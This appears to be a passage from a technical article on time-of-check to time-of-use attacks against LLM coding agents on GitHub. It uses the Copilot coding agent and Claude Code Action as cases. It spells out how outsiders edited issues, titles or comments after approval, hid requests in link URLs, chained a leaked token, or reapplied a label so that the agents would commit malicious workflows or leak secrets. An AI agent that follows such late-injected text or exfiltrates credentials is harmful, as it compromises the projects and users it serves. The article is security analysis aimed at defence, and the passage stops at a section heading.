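# Time-of-check to time-of-use attacks on LLM agents in software repositories

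## Approval, later reading and the gap between them

A time-of-check to time-of-use attack exploits the time between checking something and relying on it. Software projects face a new form of this attack when they give work to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model reads a request, plans the steps and carries them out with tools, for instance by editing files and running commands. A maintainer, who has permission to write to the project's repository, reads a stranger's request, finds it harmless and lets an agent work on it. The agent then fetches the request itself, but the stranger may have changed it since the maintainer read it.

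An invented example gives the order of events:

- **10:00** A user with no special rights opens an issue, which is a report or request posted on the project's page. It asks for the export function to write dates in a standard format.
- **10:20** A maintainer reads the issue and sees nothing wrong with it. This is the time of check.
- **10:21** The maintainer assigns the issue to the agent. Assigning it is the approval event, the action that lets the agent start.
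- **Moments later** The author edits the issue and adds a request that the maintainer has never seen. This is the late edit.
- **10:22** The agent asks the platform for the current text of the issue and starts work on what comes back. This is the time of use.
- **10:30** The author restores the original wording.

The gap runs from 10:20 to 10:22. The edit requires no break-in, because users can normally edit their own issues. The design is at fault because it attached the maintainer's approval to the issue number, and the text under that number could still change after the maintainer had judged it. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, documented this sequence for GitHub's Copilot agent. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

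### The flaw in file systems

The pattern is much older than LLMs. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gave the definition that later work on agents cites, in which a program checks for some characteristic of an object, then acts as if that characteristic still holds when it does not. The paper traces the flaw to two studies of operating-system security from 1976 and 1978. The current reference definition is MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It likewise describes a resource whose state can change between check and use in a way that invalidates the check. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on who acts first, and they usually shorten the flaw's name to TOCTOU.

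Bishop and Dilger's standard example comes from Unix. A program running with the administrator's rights has to save data to a file for an ordinary user, and it should write only where that user could have written without help. It first asks the operating system whether the user may write to the file with a certain name. If so, it makes a second request to open the file with that name, then writes to it. If the user deletes the file between the two requests and makes its name point to the system's password file, the program opens the password file with the administrator's rights. The first answer was correct when the system gave it, but it concerned a different file. According to Bishop and Dilger, several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

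The swap is possible because the content is referred to by name. A Unix program can refer to a file by its path name, which the system looks up each time, or by a file descriptor, a handle bound directly to the file. An outsider can redirect a path name to a different file between two requests, but cannot redirect a descriptor. In a repository, issue numbers, branches, version tags and web addresses work like path names. They are mutable references, which can stay the same while the content behind them changes.

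The immutable identifier is a less exact counterpart of the file descriptor. A descriptor fixes which file a program uses, but someone else may still rewrite the file's contents. Bishop and Dilger noticed that this matters more for some programs than for others. The earlier contents don't affect a program that overwrites the file, but an attacker can exploit a program that reads it by changing the contents, without swapping the file. An agent working on an issue reads it, so the attacker only has to change the issue's text while its number stays the same. A defence therefore has to fix the content as well as the object. An immutable identifier does this because it is computed from the content, so changed content gets a new identifier.

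Bishop and Dilger also split the flaw into two conditions, both of which an attacker needs. The programming condition is an interval in which a later action depends on an earlier check. The environmental condition is that the attacker can change what the check established. Their prototype scanned source code for the programming condition, but a human analyst had to assess the environmental condition separately for each system on which the software ran. The same division of labour makes sense for agents, because one agent configuration can be open to attack in a public repository, where any account holder may post an issue, and safe from outsiders in a private one where only trusted colleagues can write.

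Making the agent start faster shortens the interval between approval and reading. MITRE lists a shorter interval among its mitigations, but cautions that this "will not fix the problem" and can only make an attack harder. Where a program can lock a resource, MITRE advises locking it before the check, so that it cannot change before the program uses it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the definition to LLM agents. They place the gap between two successive tool calls, which are requests from the agent to read or do something in the outside world. For example, an agent reads a calendar and then books a meeting on the assumption that the calendar has not changed. The agent performs both the check and the use in that case. In the repository case a person performs the check, so the gap also includes the time between the maintainer's reading and approval, plus the time the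 agent needs to start. The two gaps have different components, so measurements from one setting do not transfer directly to the other.

### How a repository names and runs things

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. On GitHub, which hosts repositories, users discuss a project in issues and reply with comments. Maintainers sort issues with labels, short tags such as "bug". An issue or comment keeps the same address when its author edits it.

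Each recorded state of a repository's files is a commit, identified by an immutable commit hash. A branch is a named line of commits, and its name moves to the newest commit whenever someone adds one. Projects treat one branch, the default branch, as the official version. Someone without write permission can make a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account, and change the files there. They can then open a pull request, which proposes the changes for the original repository. If the author adds a commit to the pull request's branch after the review, the pull request includes that commit too.

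A workflow is an automated job defined by a file in the repository and started by an event. Workflows often need credentials. Some of these are secrets, which are stored credentials such as the password for publishing a new release. GitHub also issues each job a short-lived access token that lets it act on the repository. A privileged workflow is one that runs with the repository's secrets or with permission to change the repository.

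When an event occurs, the platform sends a webhook payload, a message that contains a copy of some of the content from that moment. The program that starts the agent can pass on this copy or make a live fetch, a request for the current version. The agent in the opening example made a live fetch. If it had worked from a payload that contained the issue text as of 10:21, the late edit would not have reached it.

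GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists the events that can serve as approval events. The `issues` event covers opening, editing, assigning and labelling an issue, among other actions. The `issue_comment` event covers creating, editing and deleting comments on issues and pull requests, and projects use it to let people start a job by posting a command. Each of these actions starts the job unless the workflow file narrows the list. Without that restriction, a workflow meant for new comments also runs when someone edits an old one.

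### Why a fork normally gets no privileges

Strangers can submit code to a public repository, and the platform has to let projects test that code without handing over their credentials. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the workflow file in an ordinary `pull_request` run comes from the pull request itself, so the stranger may have written the job as well as the code. GitHub therefore gives the job of a pull request from a fork a read-only token, withholds the other secrets and may require a maintainer to approve the run. An attacker gains little from a late edit to code that runs only under these limits.

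Some jobs, such as labeling incoming pull requests, need write permission. For these, GitHub offers `pull_request_target`, which grants access to secrets and a token that can write, but takes the workflow file from the default branch, where only trusted people can change it. This is safe as long as the job never runs the fork's code. Workflow authors have often broken that rule, typically to run tests that needed a secret. Security researchers call the result a "pwn request", and GitHub describes it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain compromises, attacks that reach a project's users through the software it ships.

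The `issue_comment` event also runs the workflow from the default branch, and it can expose secrets in the same way if the job fetches and runs code from a fork. It has the further weakness that a maintainer's comment of two or three words may start the job without identifying which version of the code or text the maintainer had just read.

GitHub tightened these defaults during 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard workflow step for downloading code, which by default refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code in a `pull_request_target` workflow. It does not apply this restriction to jobs started by `issue_comment` or to code that a job downloads by other means. In November, GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block `pull_request_target` from 2 December 2026, a month later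 than originally planned, unless a policy explicitly allowed it. Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour.

Both changes help protect against the execution of untrusted code. GitHub advises workflow authors to have privileged jobs treat a fork's code only as data to inspect, and never run it. The distinction between inspecting and running is fairly firm for a conventional program, but it is weaker for an LLM agent because what the agent reads can influence what it does next.

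### Prompt injection

An LLM receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, an issue might ask for the date fix and, further down, for an unrelated change to the project's build. This does not require a late edit, because the attacker can include the extra request from the start, perhaps where the page does not display it prominently, and hope that the maintainer overlooks it.

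adnanthekhan reports that GitHub does not regard prompt injection on its own as a vulnerability, and takes a similar position, calling it a weakness and leaving it to the person in charge to check what they send to an agent. There is something to be said for this where the text was on the page during the review. It cannot apply to a late edit. adnanthekhan draws the line between a text that most people would not check and one that nobody could have checked, and puts the Copilot flaw on the far side of it. However carefully the maintainer in the opening example had read the issue at 10:20, there was nothing in it to find.

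### What a late edit needs

Write t_check for the time of check, t_read for the moment when the agent reads the object, and e for the time of the edit. The attack can succeed only if three things are true together:

1. t_check < e < t_read.
2. The attacker may edit the object.
3. The agent fetches the object by a mutable reference.

The timing requirement distinguishes a late edit from similar cases. If e comes before t_check, the maintainer had a chance to see the text, and the case is ordinary prompt injection. If e comes after t_read, the agent doesn't receive the change unless it reads the object again. This can happen during a long task, and each reading has its own t_read, so text that was clean at the first reading can be different at the next.

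The approval event falls inside the gap, so the content can change before approval as well as after it. This is easy to miss because the maintainer experiences reading and approving as one act. A copy of the content protects the maintainer's judgement only if it matches what the maintainer read. Suppose the author in the example had edited the issue after the maintainer read it at 10:20 but before the assignment at 10:21. The webhook payload would then have carried the edited text, and an agent that relied on the payload would have been no safer than one that fetched the issue live.

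The right to edit corresponds to Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition and depends on the object. Whoever builds the system chooses whether to use a mutable reference. If the maintainer approves a commit hash and the agent fetches exactly that commit, which developers call pinning, a later change to the branch does not affect what the agent receives.

All of this is necessary for the attack but not sufficient. The model also has to follow the new text or run the new code, and the agent needs enough permissions for that to do damage.

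The objects that an agent reads differ a good deal in who can change them:

| Object | What the maintainer checks | What the agent reads later | Who can change it in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The title and body on the page | The current title and body under the same issue number | The issue's author, and people with write permission |
| Branch of a pull request | The changes up to the newest commit at the time | The commit to which the branch now points | The fork's owner, and anyone else who may write to the branch |
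| Linked web page or file | The page as it looked, if the maintainer followed the link | Whatever the address now returns | Whoever controls the site |
| Outside code under a version tag | The tag, and sometimes the code behind it | The code to which the tag now points | Whoever controls the other repository |

The content behind a version tag can change for legitimate reasons. When GitHub introduced its safer checkout step, it planned to add the refusal to older versions on 16 July 2026. Workflows that referenced `actions/checkout@v4` would get the new behaviour without anyone editing them, while those pinned to a specific commit hash would keep the old code until someone upgraded them. An attacker who controlled a tag could change what workflows run in the same way. Pinning to a hash guards against this, but it also delays security fixes.

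Linked pages and outside code are harder to watch than the issue itself. GitHub handles every edit to an issue and can record it, but a change on someone else's website leaves no trace in the repository. References also form chains. An issue may link to a setup page, and the page may name a script. Bishop and Dilger proved the corresponding result for path names, in which each directory leads to the next. Let w(I, x) be true if an untrusted user can change, during the interval I, what the name x points to. For a file f inside directories d₁ to dₙ,

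w(I, d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One changeable link is enough to make the whole path untrustworthy. By the same reasoning, a project that fixes the issue text but lets the agent fetch the setup page live has left both the page and the script open to a late edit.

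## Issue text changed after the issue is assigned to an agent

GitHub released its Copilot coding agent in public preview on 19 May 2025. Two days later, adnanthekhan reported to GitHub that editing an issue after it was assigned to the agent could give an outsider the repository's secrets. *Split-Second Side Doors* (Proulx, 2025) describes the same flaw. Proulx, a researcher at the security company BoostSecurity, found it independently after coming across a similar one in an NVIDIA bot.

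When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent writes the code, pushes it to a new branch in the project's own repository, not a fork, and opens a pull request for people to review. GitHub gives workflows on such branches access to secrets and a token with write access, because normally only someone with write permission can push to them.

Copilot also had a separate permission to create and change workflow files. Proulx explains that an automated job's access token normally cannot do this on GitHub, even if it can write to the rest of the repository. A stranger's request to Copilot could therefore become a job on a trusted branch.

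GitHub had foreseen part of this risk and held every workflow run that Copilot triggered until someone with write access approved it. adnanthekhan contrasts this with GitHub's treatment of Dependabot, its service for updating a project's dependencies. Workflows triggered by Dependabot's pull requests get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, so a malicious update can steal less even if the workflow runs. Copilot's workflows could run with full privileges, and the approval was the only barrier.

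### From the edited issue to the repository's secrets

The attack went through six steps:

1. An outsider opened a reasonable feature request. In adnanthekhan's test, it asked for a document about software development practices.
2. A maintainer read the issue and assigned it to Copilot.
3. The outsider changed the issue before Copilot read it, so that it also asked for a new workflow. Proulx puts this part of the gap at about three seconds.
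4. Copilot read the changed text and planned both pieces of work. The outsider restored the original wording and could delete the intermediate version from the edit history.
5. Copilot committed the new workflow to its branch.
6. The outsider opened a pull request from a fork, with Copilot's branch as its target. This started the workflow with access to the repository's secrets.

The attack did not require the maintainer to merge anything. A careful review of Copilot's pull request could have found the unexpected workflow file, but the outsider could start the workflow as soon as the file was on the branch, before anyone reviewed it.

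In adnanthekhan's demonstration, the workflow passed the secrets to code from another repository, which the attacker would control. The attacker would also have had a token with full write access, and could have used it and the secrets to tamper with the project and the software it shipped. adnanthekhan considered the flaw high severity because the victim only had to use the feature as intended, by assigning an issue.

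Two researchers found the flaw separately and GitHub paid a bounty for the first report, so the attack almost certainly worked. Its reliability is less clear, because neither researcher gives a success rate over repeated attempts or reports an attack on a real project.

### Why the maintainer could not have seen the added text

A maintainer can read an issue on its web page or retrieve its raw text through GitHub's API. The raw text can contain things that the page does not display. For example, adnanthekhan put the additional request inside a link's URL. Putting it in an image's alt text, which the page does not normally display, also worked until GitHub patched it.

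The outsider added the request after the maintainer had assigned the issue, so retrieving the raw text at the time of assignment would not have exposed it, though it would have exposed a request hidden in this way from the start. At that point, the API returned a version as harmless as the one on the page. After the outsider restored the wording, both showed the harmless version again.

Hiding the request in a link therefore only concealed it from someone who looked at the issue during the few seconds the altered version was up. The maintainer's first real chance to notice the extra work was in Copilot's plan and code, after the agent had already accepted the task.

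### Why the approval rule did not cover the outsider's trigger

GitHub's approval rule depended on who triggered the workflow, regardless of who wrote it. Copilot wrote the malicious workflow, but the outsider triggered it by opening a pull request, and the rule did not apply to outsiders.

GitHub had other restrictions for outsiders, but they did not cover this case either. The three kinds of run compare as follows, as the rules stood in May 2025:

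| What starts the run | Source of the workflow file | Restriction | Access if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot pushes to its own branch | Copilot's branch | A person with write access must approve the run | Can include secrets and a token that can write |
| An outsider opens a pull request that starts a `pull_request` workflow | The pull request | GitHub limits the job's access and may require approval | Read-only token, no other secrets |
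| An outsider opens a pull request into Copilot's branch that starts a `pull_request_target` workflow | Copilot's branch | None | Can include secrets and a token that can write |

As The Hacker News (2026) explains, a `pull_request_target` workflow starts without manual approval when someone opens, reopens or adds commits to a pull request. This makes sense if trusted project members wrote the workflow file. In May 2025, however, GitHub took the file from the base branch, the branch the pull request proposes to change. An outsider could choose any branch in the repository as the base, including the one Copilot had just created.

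GitHub thus assumed that a file on a branch inside the repository came from someone trusted. Copilot had permission to write there, but it was following a stranger's instructions. GitHub would have stopped this attack if it had held every workflow written by Copilot until a person approved the file, regardless of who tried to start the workflow.

### The reports and the fixes

GitHub dealt with the outsider's trigger first and the race later:

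| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | adnanthekhan reports the flaw |
| 22 May 2025 | adnanthekhan reports a second way to exploit the agent |
| 22 or 23 May 2025 | GitHub stops pull requests into Copilot's branches from starting `pull_request_target` workflows |
| 3 June 2025 | Proulx reports the flaw, and GitHub classes the report as a duplicate the next day |
| July 2025 | GitHub fixes the race |
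| 31 July 2025 | GitHub pays adnanthekhan a bounty for the first report |
| 10 November 2025 | GitHub confirms to Proulx that it has fixed the flaw |
| 2 December 2025 | adnanthekhan finds that the second vulnerability still works |
| 8 December 2025 | GitHub changes where every `pull_request_target` workflow comes from |

The text of adnanthekhan's account dates the first fix to 22 May, but its timeline dates it to 23 May. Either way, GitHub closed the known route to the secrets within two days of the report.

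The race condition remained open for at least another five weeks. An outsider could presumably still have changed the task after a maintainer assigned it, and Copilot could then have put unwanted code into its pull request. But the outsider could no longer use `pull_request_target` to run a workflow from Copilot's branch, so the damage would have depended much more on whether a person approved or merged Copilot's code.

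There is no public confirmation that the vulnerability in the second report has been fixed. adnanthekhan promised to add the details to the write-up once GitHub had fixed it, and they were still missing in late July 2026, though GitHub may have fixed it without the write-up being updated. adnanthekhan also writes that Copilot users face no risk from attackers who change issues and run workflows without approval. That assurance is best read as covering only the first report, since the vulnerability in the second still worked in December 2025.

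### The December 2025 change to `pull_request_target`

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has taken the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the repository's default branch, whichever branch the pull request targets. If an agent writes a new workflow on a side branch, an outsider can no longer start it through this event unless someone first merges the file into the default branch. This change also protects repositories that use other agents and bots, whereas the May fix covered only branches created by Copilot.

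GitHub said in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) that it made the change because attackers had been exploiting old workflows that remained on other branches, not because of the Copilot attack. Even after a project fixed a dangerous workflow on its default branch, an outsider could choose an older branch as the base and run the unfixed version. The Copilot attack also relied on choosing the base branch, but it used a new file instead of an old one left behind.

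The change also affected environments, which let a project reserve secrets for jobs from particular branches. GitHub used to check those restrictions against the branch containing the proposed changes. For `pull_request_target`, it now checks them against the default branch, which outsiders do not control, so some projects had to rewrite their branch rules.

The safer checkout step of June 2026 would have done little to stop the Copilot attack. GitHub lets a workflow's author turn the protection off in the workflow file, and the outsider had effectively dictated what that file said. The demonstration also sent the secrets to code from a separate repository, so the theft did not depend on downloading code from the fork.

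### The approval rule since 2025

GitHub still requires approval by default before workflows run on Copilot's changes, but since March 2026 repository administrators have been able to turn this requirement off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges the security risk but notes that waiting for human approval delays test results for Copilot's work.

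adnanthekhan had predicted something similar: developers would tire of approving runs and automate the approvals, leaving the review of the original request, which a late edit gets around, as the main safeguard. With approval turned off, an attacker might not need a separate pull request to start a malicious workflow, since Copilot's own push could do it. GitHub warns administrators that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

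adnanthekhan complained that GitHub reserved the blanket hold on workflow runs for Copilot, so developers of competing agents could not offer the same protection.

### What Copilot reads after assignment

GitHub now tells users assigning an issue sends Copilot the title, the description, any existing comments and any extra instructions from the person who assigns it. Elsewhere in its documentation, GitHub says Copilot receives the issue's contents "at assignment time" and does not see later comments. People who want to change the task after that should comment on Copilot's pull request.

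GitHub's documentation suggests that Copilot works only from a copy of the issue made when the issue is assigned, which would prevent a late edit like the one in 2025 from reaching it. However, the documentation explicitly rules out only new comments and does not mention later edits to the title or description. adnanthekhan reports that GitHub fixed the race but does not describe how.

Proulx identified the missing protection as a check that the text was last edited before the approval event. This would amount to a trigger cutoff, a rule that excludes anything created or edited after that event. GitHub could have stopped the attack that the two researchers demonstrated either by adding this check or by saving a copy of the text at assignment.

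GitHub also says that only people with write access can start Copilot, and that it withholds everyone else's comments from the agent. It removes some hidden text too, such as HTML comments. The issue's description remains the obvious opening for an outsider, because Copilot needs it to identify the task.

Projects can now set up automations that start Copilot without a person assigning each task, for instance whenever someone opens an issue. By default, these automations ignore events from users without write access. If a project changes that setting, an outsider can start the agent on a request that no maintainer has read, so they don't need to edit an issue after it has been assigned.

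Copying the issue text at assignment does not protect against edits made after a maintainer reads the issue but before they assign it. That interval may be much longer than the three seconds in which the 2025 attack took place, although the outsider would have to guess when the maintainer had finished reading.

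## Titles, comments and labels changed after an agent is triggered

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's LLM, Claude, as an agent inside a project's own GitHub workflows. Its public source code and release notes show how Anthropic has tried to keep Claude from reading content that an attacker changed after approval. Anthropic started with comments in August 2025 and moved on to titles and descriptions in early 2026. Researchers kept finding other things that an attacker could change after approval, most recently in August 2026.

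### How the action starts and what it reads

A maintainer can start the action by mentioning Claude in a comment or, if the project has set this up, by assigning or labelling an issue. The action then usually runs in tag mode, in which it collects the contents of the issue or pull request and builds a prompt from them. A project can also use agent mode, in which the workflow file supplies a fixed prompt, for example to label every new issue.

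The action first checks whether the account behind the event has write or administrator access to the repository, and stops if it doesn't (RyotaK, 2026). In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK, a security researcher at GMO Flatt Security, notes that this check is important because by default the action can read and change the project's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files.

The permission check verifies who started the run but doesn't cover what the agent will read. In the version of tag mode that Anthropic was using in August 2025, the action fetched the current title, description and comments from GitHub after the check. For pull requests, it also fetched the reviews and changed files. Any of these could have changed since the maintainer started the run.

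### The cutoff for comments and reviews

Anthropic's first fix for this problem in *Claude Code Action* dates from 29 August 2025, and Anthropic released it in version 1.0.3. According to the developer's note, it was meant to stop attackers from editing existing comments to inject harmful content after someone had triggered Claude.

The repair is a trigger cutoff. The action first needs T, the time of the approval event. If a comment started the run, the webhook payload includes the time at which its author posted it, and the action uses that as T. For each comment in the thread, let c be the time of posting and m the time of the last edit. The comment goes into the prompt only if

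c ≤ T and m ≤ T.

For a comment that nobody has edited, only the first condition applies.

Suppose a maintainer calls Claude at 14:00 in a thread that contains a comment from 13:30. If the comment's author edits it at 14:01, before the live fetch, the action drops the whole comment, so the agent receives neither the old wording nor the new. An attacker can no longer use such an edit to add text to the prompt, but can still use it to remove their own earlier comment. A maintainer who corrects a typo in a comment at the wrong moment would accidentally remove that comment from the prompt.

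The first version of the cutoff could find T only when a comment or review had started the run. If a maintainer had started it by assigning or labelling an issue, the code had no value for T and let all comments through. Anthropic's note describes the change as backward compatible "with graceful degradation". This kept existing workflows running, but when the action could not work out T, the run continued without the protection.

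The August code also appears to have passed reviews on without filtering them, although it applied the cutoff to reviews when it looked for images to download. This would explain why OCDevel, a podcast, listed the filtering of reviews and inline review comments by trigger time as a new fix when it recommended version 1.0.157 in June 2026. A podcast is a weak source for a security fix, but if its summary is accurate, reviews remained open to late edits for about nine months after Anthropic first announced a filter for them.

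### Titles and descriptions taken from the webhook payload

The cutoff also did not cover the title or description. John Stawinski, a security researcher, found that an outsider could change a pull request's title after a maintainer had posted the command that starts Claude. This is the same race as in Copilot, but with different text. The flaw scored 7.7 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

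Stawinski first reported the problem in July 2025, and the fix came in January 2026. Anthropic introduced the comment cutoff between those dates, but it did not solve the problem for titles. The action can leave out a suspicious comment and still have a task to work on, but leaving out the title or description might remove the request itself.

Anthropic therefore handled titles differently, and the action now takes the title from the webhook payload instead of fetching it, according to the developer's note in Anthropic's *Claude Code Action*. The developers also added a test for this race and a step that cleans up titles before they enter the prompt. Anthropic's *Releases* lists the fix under version 1.0.29, which was available by 10 January 2026.

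About four weeks later, in early February 2026, Anthropic released version 1.0.45, which also takes the original description from the webhook payload. Between the two releases, the agent could still have received an approved title with a description that someone had rewritten after the approval event.

Copying text from the webhook payload works better for the agent's task than a cutoff. If an attacker edits the description after the event, the agent still gets the original and can do the work the maintainer asked for. But the payload contains only part of the thread, so the action still has to fetch older comments live and needs both methods. Neither method covers edits made after the maintainer reads the thread but before the approval event.

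### A stolen token that could edit a trusted user's issue

In the cases so far, the attacker could edit the text because they had written it. RyotaK described a way for an outsider to edit an issue written by someone the project trusts. The method required two workflows, and the first gave the attacker the access needed to attack the second.

The first workflow sorted new issues. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so projects wanted this workflow to run for people without write access too. Anthropic had added an option for this, `allowed_non_write_users`, in version 1.0.6 in September 2025. The option bypasses the permission check. Anthropic described it as risky in the documentation and advised projects to use it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But RyotaK pointed out that a job that can label issues can also edit them, including issues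 written by maintainers.

The second workflow was the default one that projects got when they set up the action. It ran in tag mode and responded to requests from users with write access. The attack combined them in this order:

1. An outsider opened an issue that caused Claude, in the first workflow, to reveal the job's access token. Claude put it in the summary of the run, which anyone could read.
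2. A trusted user mentioned Claude in an issue or comment. The second workflow's permission check passed.
3. The outsider used the stolen token to change the issue before the second workflow fetched it.
4. Claude read the altered issue and revealed the credentials that the second workflow used to identify itself.
5. The outsider exchanged these for a token that could change the project's code and workflow files.

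The third step is the late edit, which required the stolen token because GitHub would not otherwise have let the outsider change another person's issue. In Bishop and Dilger's terms, the first workflow created the environmental condition for an attack on the second. A project that reviewed only the second workflow could have correctly concluded that outsiders could not edit its maintainers' issues.

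The default workflow could also give an attacker more access than a maintainer would expect from the read permissions in the workflow file. Those permissions only let it read code, issues and pull requests, but it could also request a signed proof of its identity. Anthropic's server would exchange that proof for an access token with write access. The token belonged to the Claude GitHub App, the account through which the action works on repositories.

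Checking the author's name would not have helped in this case, because an issue edited with a stolen token still has the trusted user as its author. The author filter for comments that Anthropic added in version 1.0.37, in January 2026, can exclude strangers' comments but would not catch such an edit.

RyotaK reported these configuration problems to Anthropic on 17 January 2026, and several rounds of fixes and new bypasses followed between February and April. Anthropic stopped publishing the run summary by default, which closed one route for leaking the token. In March, it released version 1.0.77. When a project uses the `allowed_non_write_users` option, this version removes credentials from the environment of programs that Claude starts. According to RyotaK, Anthropic also made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts, to stop the late edit.

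This last account differs slightly from the February release notes, according to which the action keeps the issue's description but uses the original copy. The difference matters little for this attack because the altered text would not reach the prompt either way. RyotaK considers the reported flaws fixed as of version 1.0.94. Anthropic gave them a combined CVSS score of 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses.

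Attackers exploited variants of the first workflow's misconfiguration before RyotaK published the article on 1 June 2026. One such attack hit Cline, another AI coding tool, in February. RyotaK does not report that any of these attacks used a late edit, or how often late edits succeeded in testing. A real attacker would have needed a trusted user to call Claude while the stolen token was still valid, and GitHub's job tokens are short-lived. But the risky setting appeared in Anthropic's official example and in some of its own repositories, and many projects had therefore copied the first half of the chain.

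### Two limits of the early 2026 repairs

RyotaK had also found that the permission check let through any GitHub App, a kind of automated account, regardless of what that App was allowed to do in the repository. Someone without any rights in a public project could create an App and use it to open an issue there. Tag mode also checked that the account belonged to a person, but agent mode did not.

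RyotaK reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) merged the missing check into agent mode on 15 January. A few days later, developers of a Linux kernel testing project reported that the fix had broken their automated code reviews. They had been relying on the bug without knowing it, and had to list the bots they wanted to allow.

The App could include the harmful text from the start, so this attack did not need a late edit. It matters here because every cutoff depends on the right person having started the run. If an attacker can pass the permission check, T is the time of the attacker's own event, and everything they wrote before it counts as approved.

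Agent mode raises another problem because the model may fetch an issue's text after it has started working. In the issue-sorting workflow that RyotaK examined in Anthropic's Claude Code repository, the prompt contained the repository name and issue number but not the issue's text. Claude had to fetch the current text with a tool, and could fetch it again later in the task.

Anthropic's notes on the title fix describe a change to tag mode, where the action assembles the prompt before Claude starts. Saving the title in that prompt doesn't affect what a tool returns if Claude fetches the issue again. A project that gives an agent such a tool would need to apply the same rule to the tool's output, or the agent could still read an edit made after the trigger.

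### A label that moved the cutoff

By the summer of 2026, Claude Code Action had a cutoff for runs started by a label, which it had lacked a year earlier. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how someone without write access could move that cutoff, and Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* gives a second account of the finding. Jha and Sood both write for CodeAnt AI, which sells code review and security testing, and they tested version 1.0.185.

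The attacker in this case has GitHub's triage role, which projects give to people who help sort issues. The role lets them comment and manage labels but not change code. If they apply the label that starts Claude, the action checks their permissions and refuses to run, but the label is still applied and GitHub records it in the issue's history.

The action's use of the issue's event history caused the problem. When a comment starts a run, the action can take T from the webhook payload. For a label, it instead retrieved the event history from GitHub and used the most recent time anyone had applied a label with that name. It did not check whether that event had started the run, or whether the same person was responsible. Sood's references include a code change titled "derive trigger timestamps for issue and pull request events", which may have introduced this lookup.

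CodeAnt's test used the following times:

- **09:59** The issue already contains a task written by a maintainer.
- **10:01** The maintainer applies the label that starts Claude. The permission check passes.
- **10:02** The triage collaborator posts a comment.
- **10:03** The triage collaborator removes the label and applies it again.
- **Afterwards** The maintainer's run retrieves the issue's history and takes 10:03 as its cutoff.

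The correct cutoff was 10:01, which would have excluded the comment from 10:02. The filter worked as designed, but it received the later cutoff and so treated the comment as part of the conversation that the maintainer had approved.

In symbols, let e₀ be the event that the permission check approved and t(e) the time of an event e. The cutoff should have been T = t(e₀). The action instead used

T′ = max t(e),

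taken over all events in which someone applied a label with the same name. T′ can never be earlier than T, so the mistake could only let in more text. Anyone who could reapply the label could increase T′, including people who could not start the agent.

Adding a comment has the same effect as editing old text, because either way the agent reads something that was not there when the maintainer approved the task. The triage collaborator took only actions that GitHub allows for their role, and did not need to impersonate the maintainer or tamper with the webhook payload.

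### CodeAnt's controls and the limits of the test

The researchers compared the attack with four other cases:

| Case | Permission check | Cutoff | Comment from 10:02 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The triage collaborator tries to start the run | Fails | None | Not read | No changes |
| Only the maintainer applies the label | Passes | 10:01 | Left out | No file with the attacker's value |
| Someone later applies a different label | Passes | 10:01 | Left out | No file with the attacker's value |
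| The triage collaborator reapplies the same label | Passes for the maintainer's event | 10:03 | Included | File committed and pushed |
| The same, but the action must match the event to the maintainer | Passes for the maintainer's event | 10:01 | Left out | No file with the attacker's value |

These cases make the explanation convincing because the comment entered the prompt only when a newer event had the same label name and the action ignored who caused that event. An event with a different label had no effect, so later activity on the issue was not enough alone.

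CodeAnt tested the flaw in two stages. It first ran the action's unmodified code for the permission check, the cutoff and the prompt, using simulated GitHub responses. Three runs of each case produced identical prompts. It then used the version of Claude Code bundled with the action and its real tool settings to see whether the comment could change a repository.

In the second stage, the maintainer asked Claude to copy the latest value of a release setting from the conversation into a file, then commit and push it. The attacker's comment contained only a value for that setting, with no instruction to ignore the task or do anything harmful. Whenever the comment reached Claude, the attacker's value ended up in a commit. When the cutoff excluded the comment, no file or branch appeared.

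The finding is more than a case of prompt injection, because a model that refused every suspicious instruction could still have used the attacker's value. The maintainer had asked it to take a value from the conversation, and the text didn't show that the attacker's value had arrived after the agent was triggered.

The test is less informative about how often the attack would work in practice. CodeAnt chose a task in which a single value from a comment would decide the result. Many tasks would give a late comment less influence, and Jha does not claim that every such comment would cause harmful code to run. CodeAnt also ran everything on a local repository with synthetic credentials. It describes using a local "model fixture", which suggests that a stand-in supplied the model's answers. If so, the second stage shows that the action's tools would carry the change into a commit, but it is weak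 evidence about how Claude would respond.

The simulated times also don't show whether an attacker could act quickly enough. In a real repository, the collaborator would have to post the comment and reapply the label before the maintainer's run retrieved the history. CodeAnt acknowledges this condition but does not measure the time available. The attack would also require a workflow that is triggered by a label and can write to the repository, and the attacker would need the triage role, which strangers do not have.

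According to CodeAnt, Anthropic validated the report on 13 August 2026, eight days after receiving it, and gave it a CVSS score of 7.5 (high severity). The score assumes serious possible harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. CodeAnt's demonstration showed harm only to integrity, an unwanted file. All of these details come from CodeAnt, which has a commercial interest in such findings.

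As of 24 August 2026, CodeAnt knew of no confirmed fix, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has released one since. Until a project can confirm it has a fixed version, CodeAnt recommends letting only people with write access apply the label that starts Claude. It also advises projects to review any files, commits and branches from these runs before other automated jobs use them.

### Why one repair at a time left gaps

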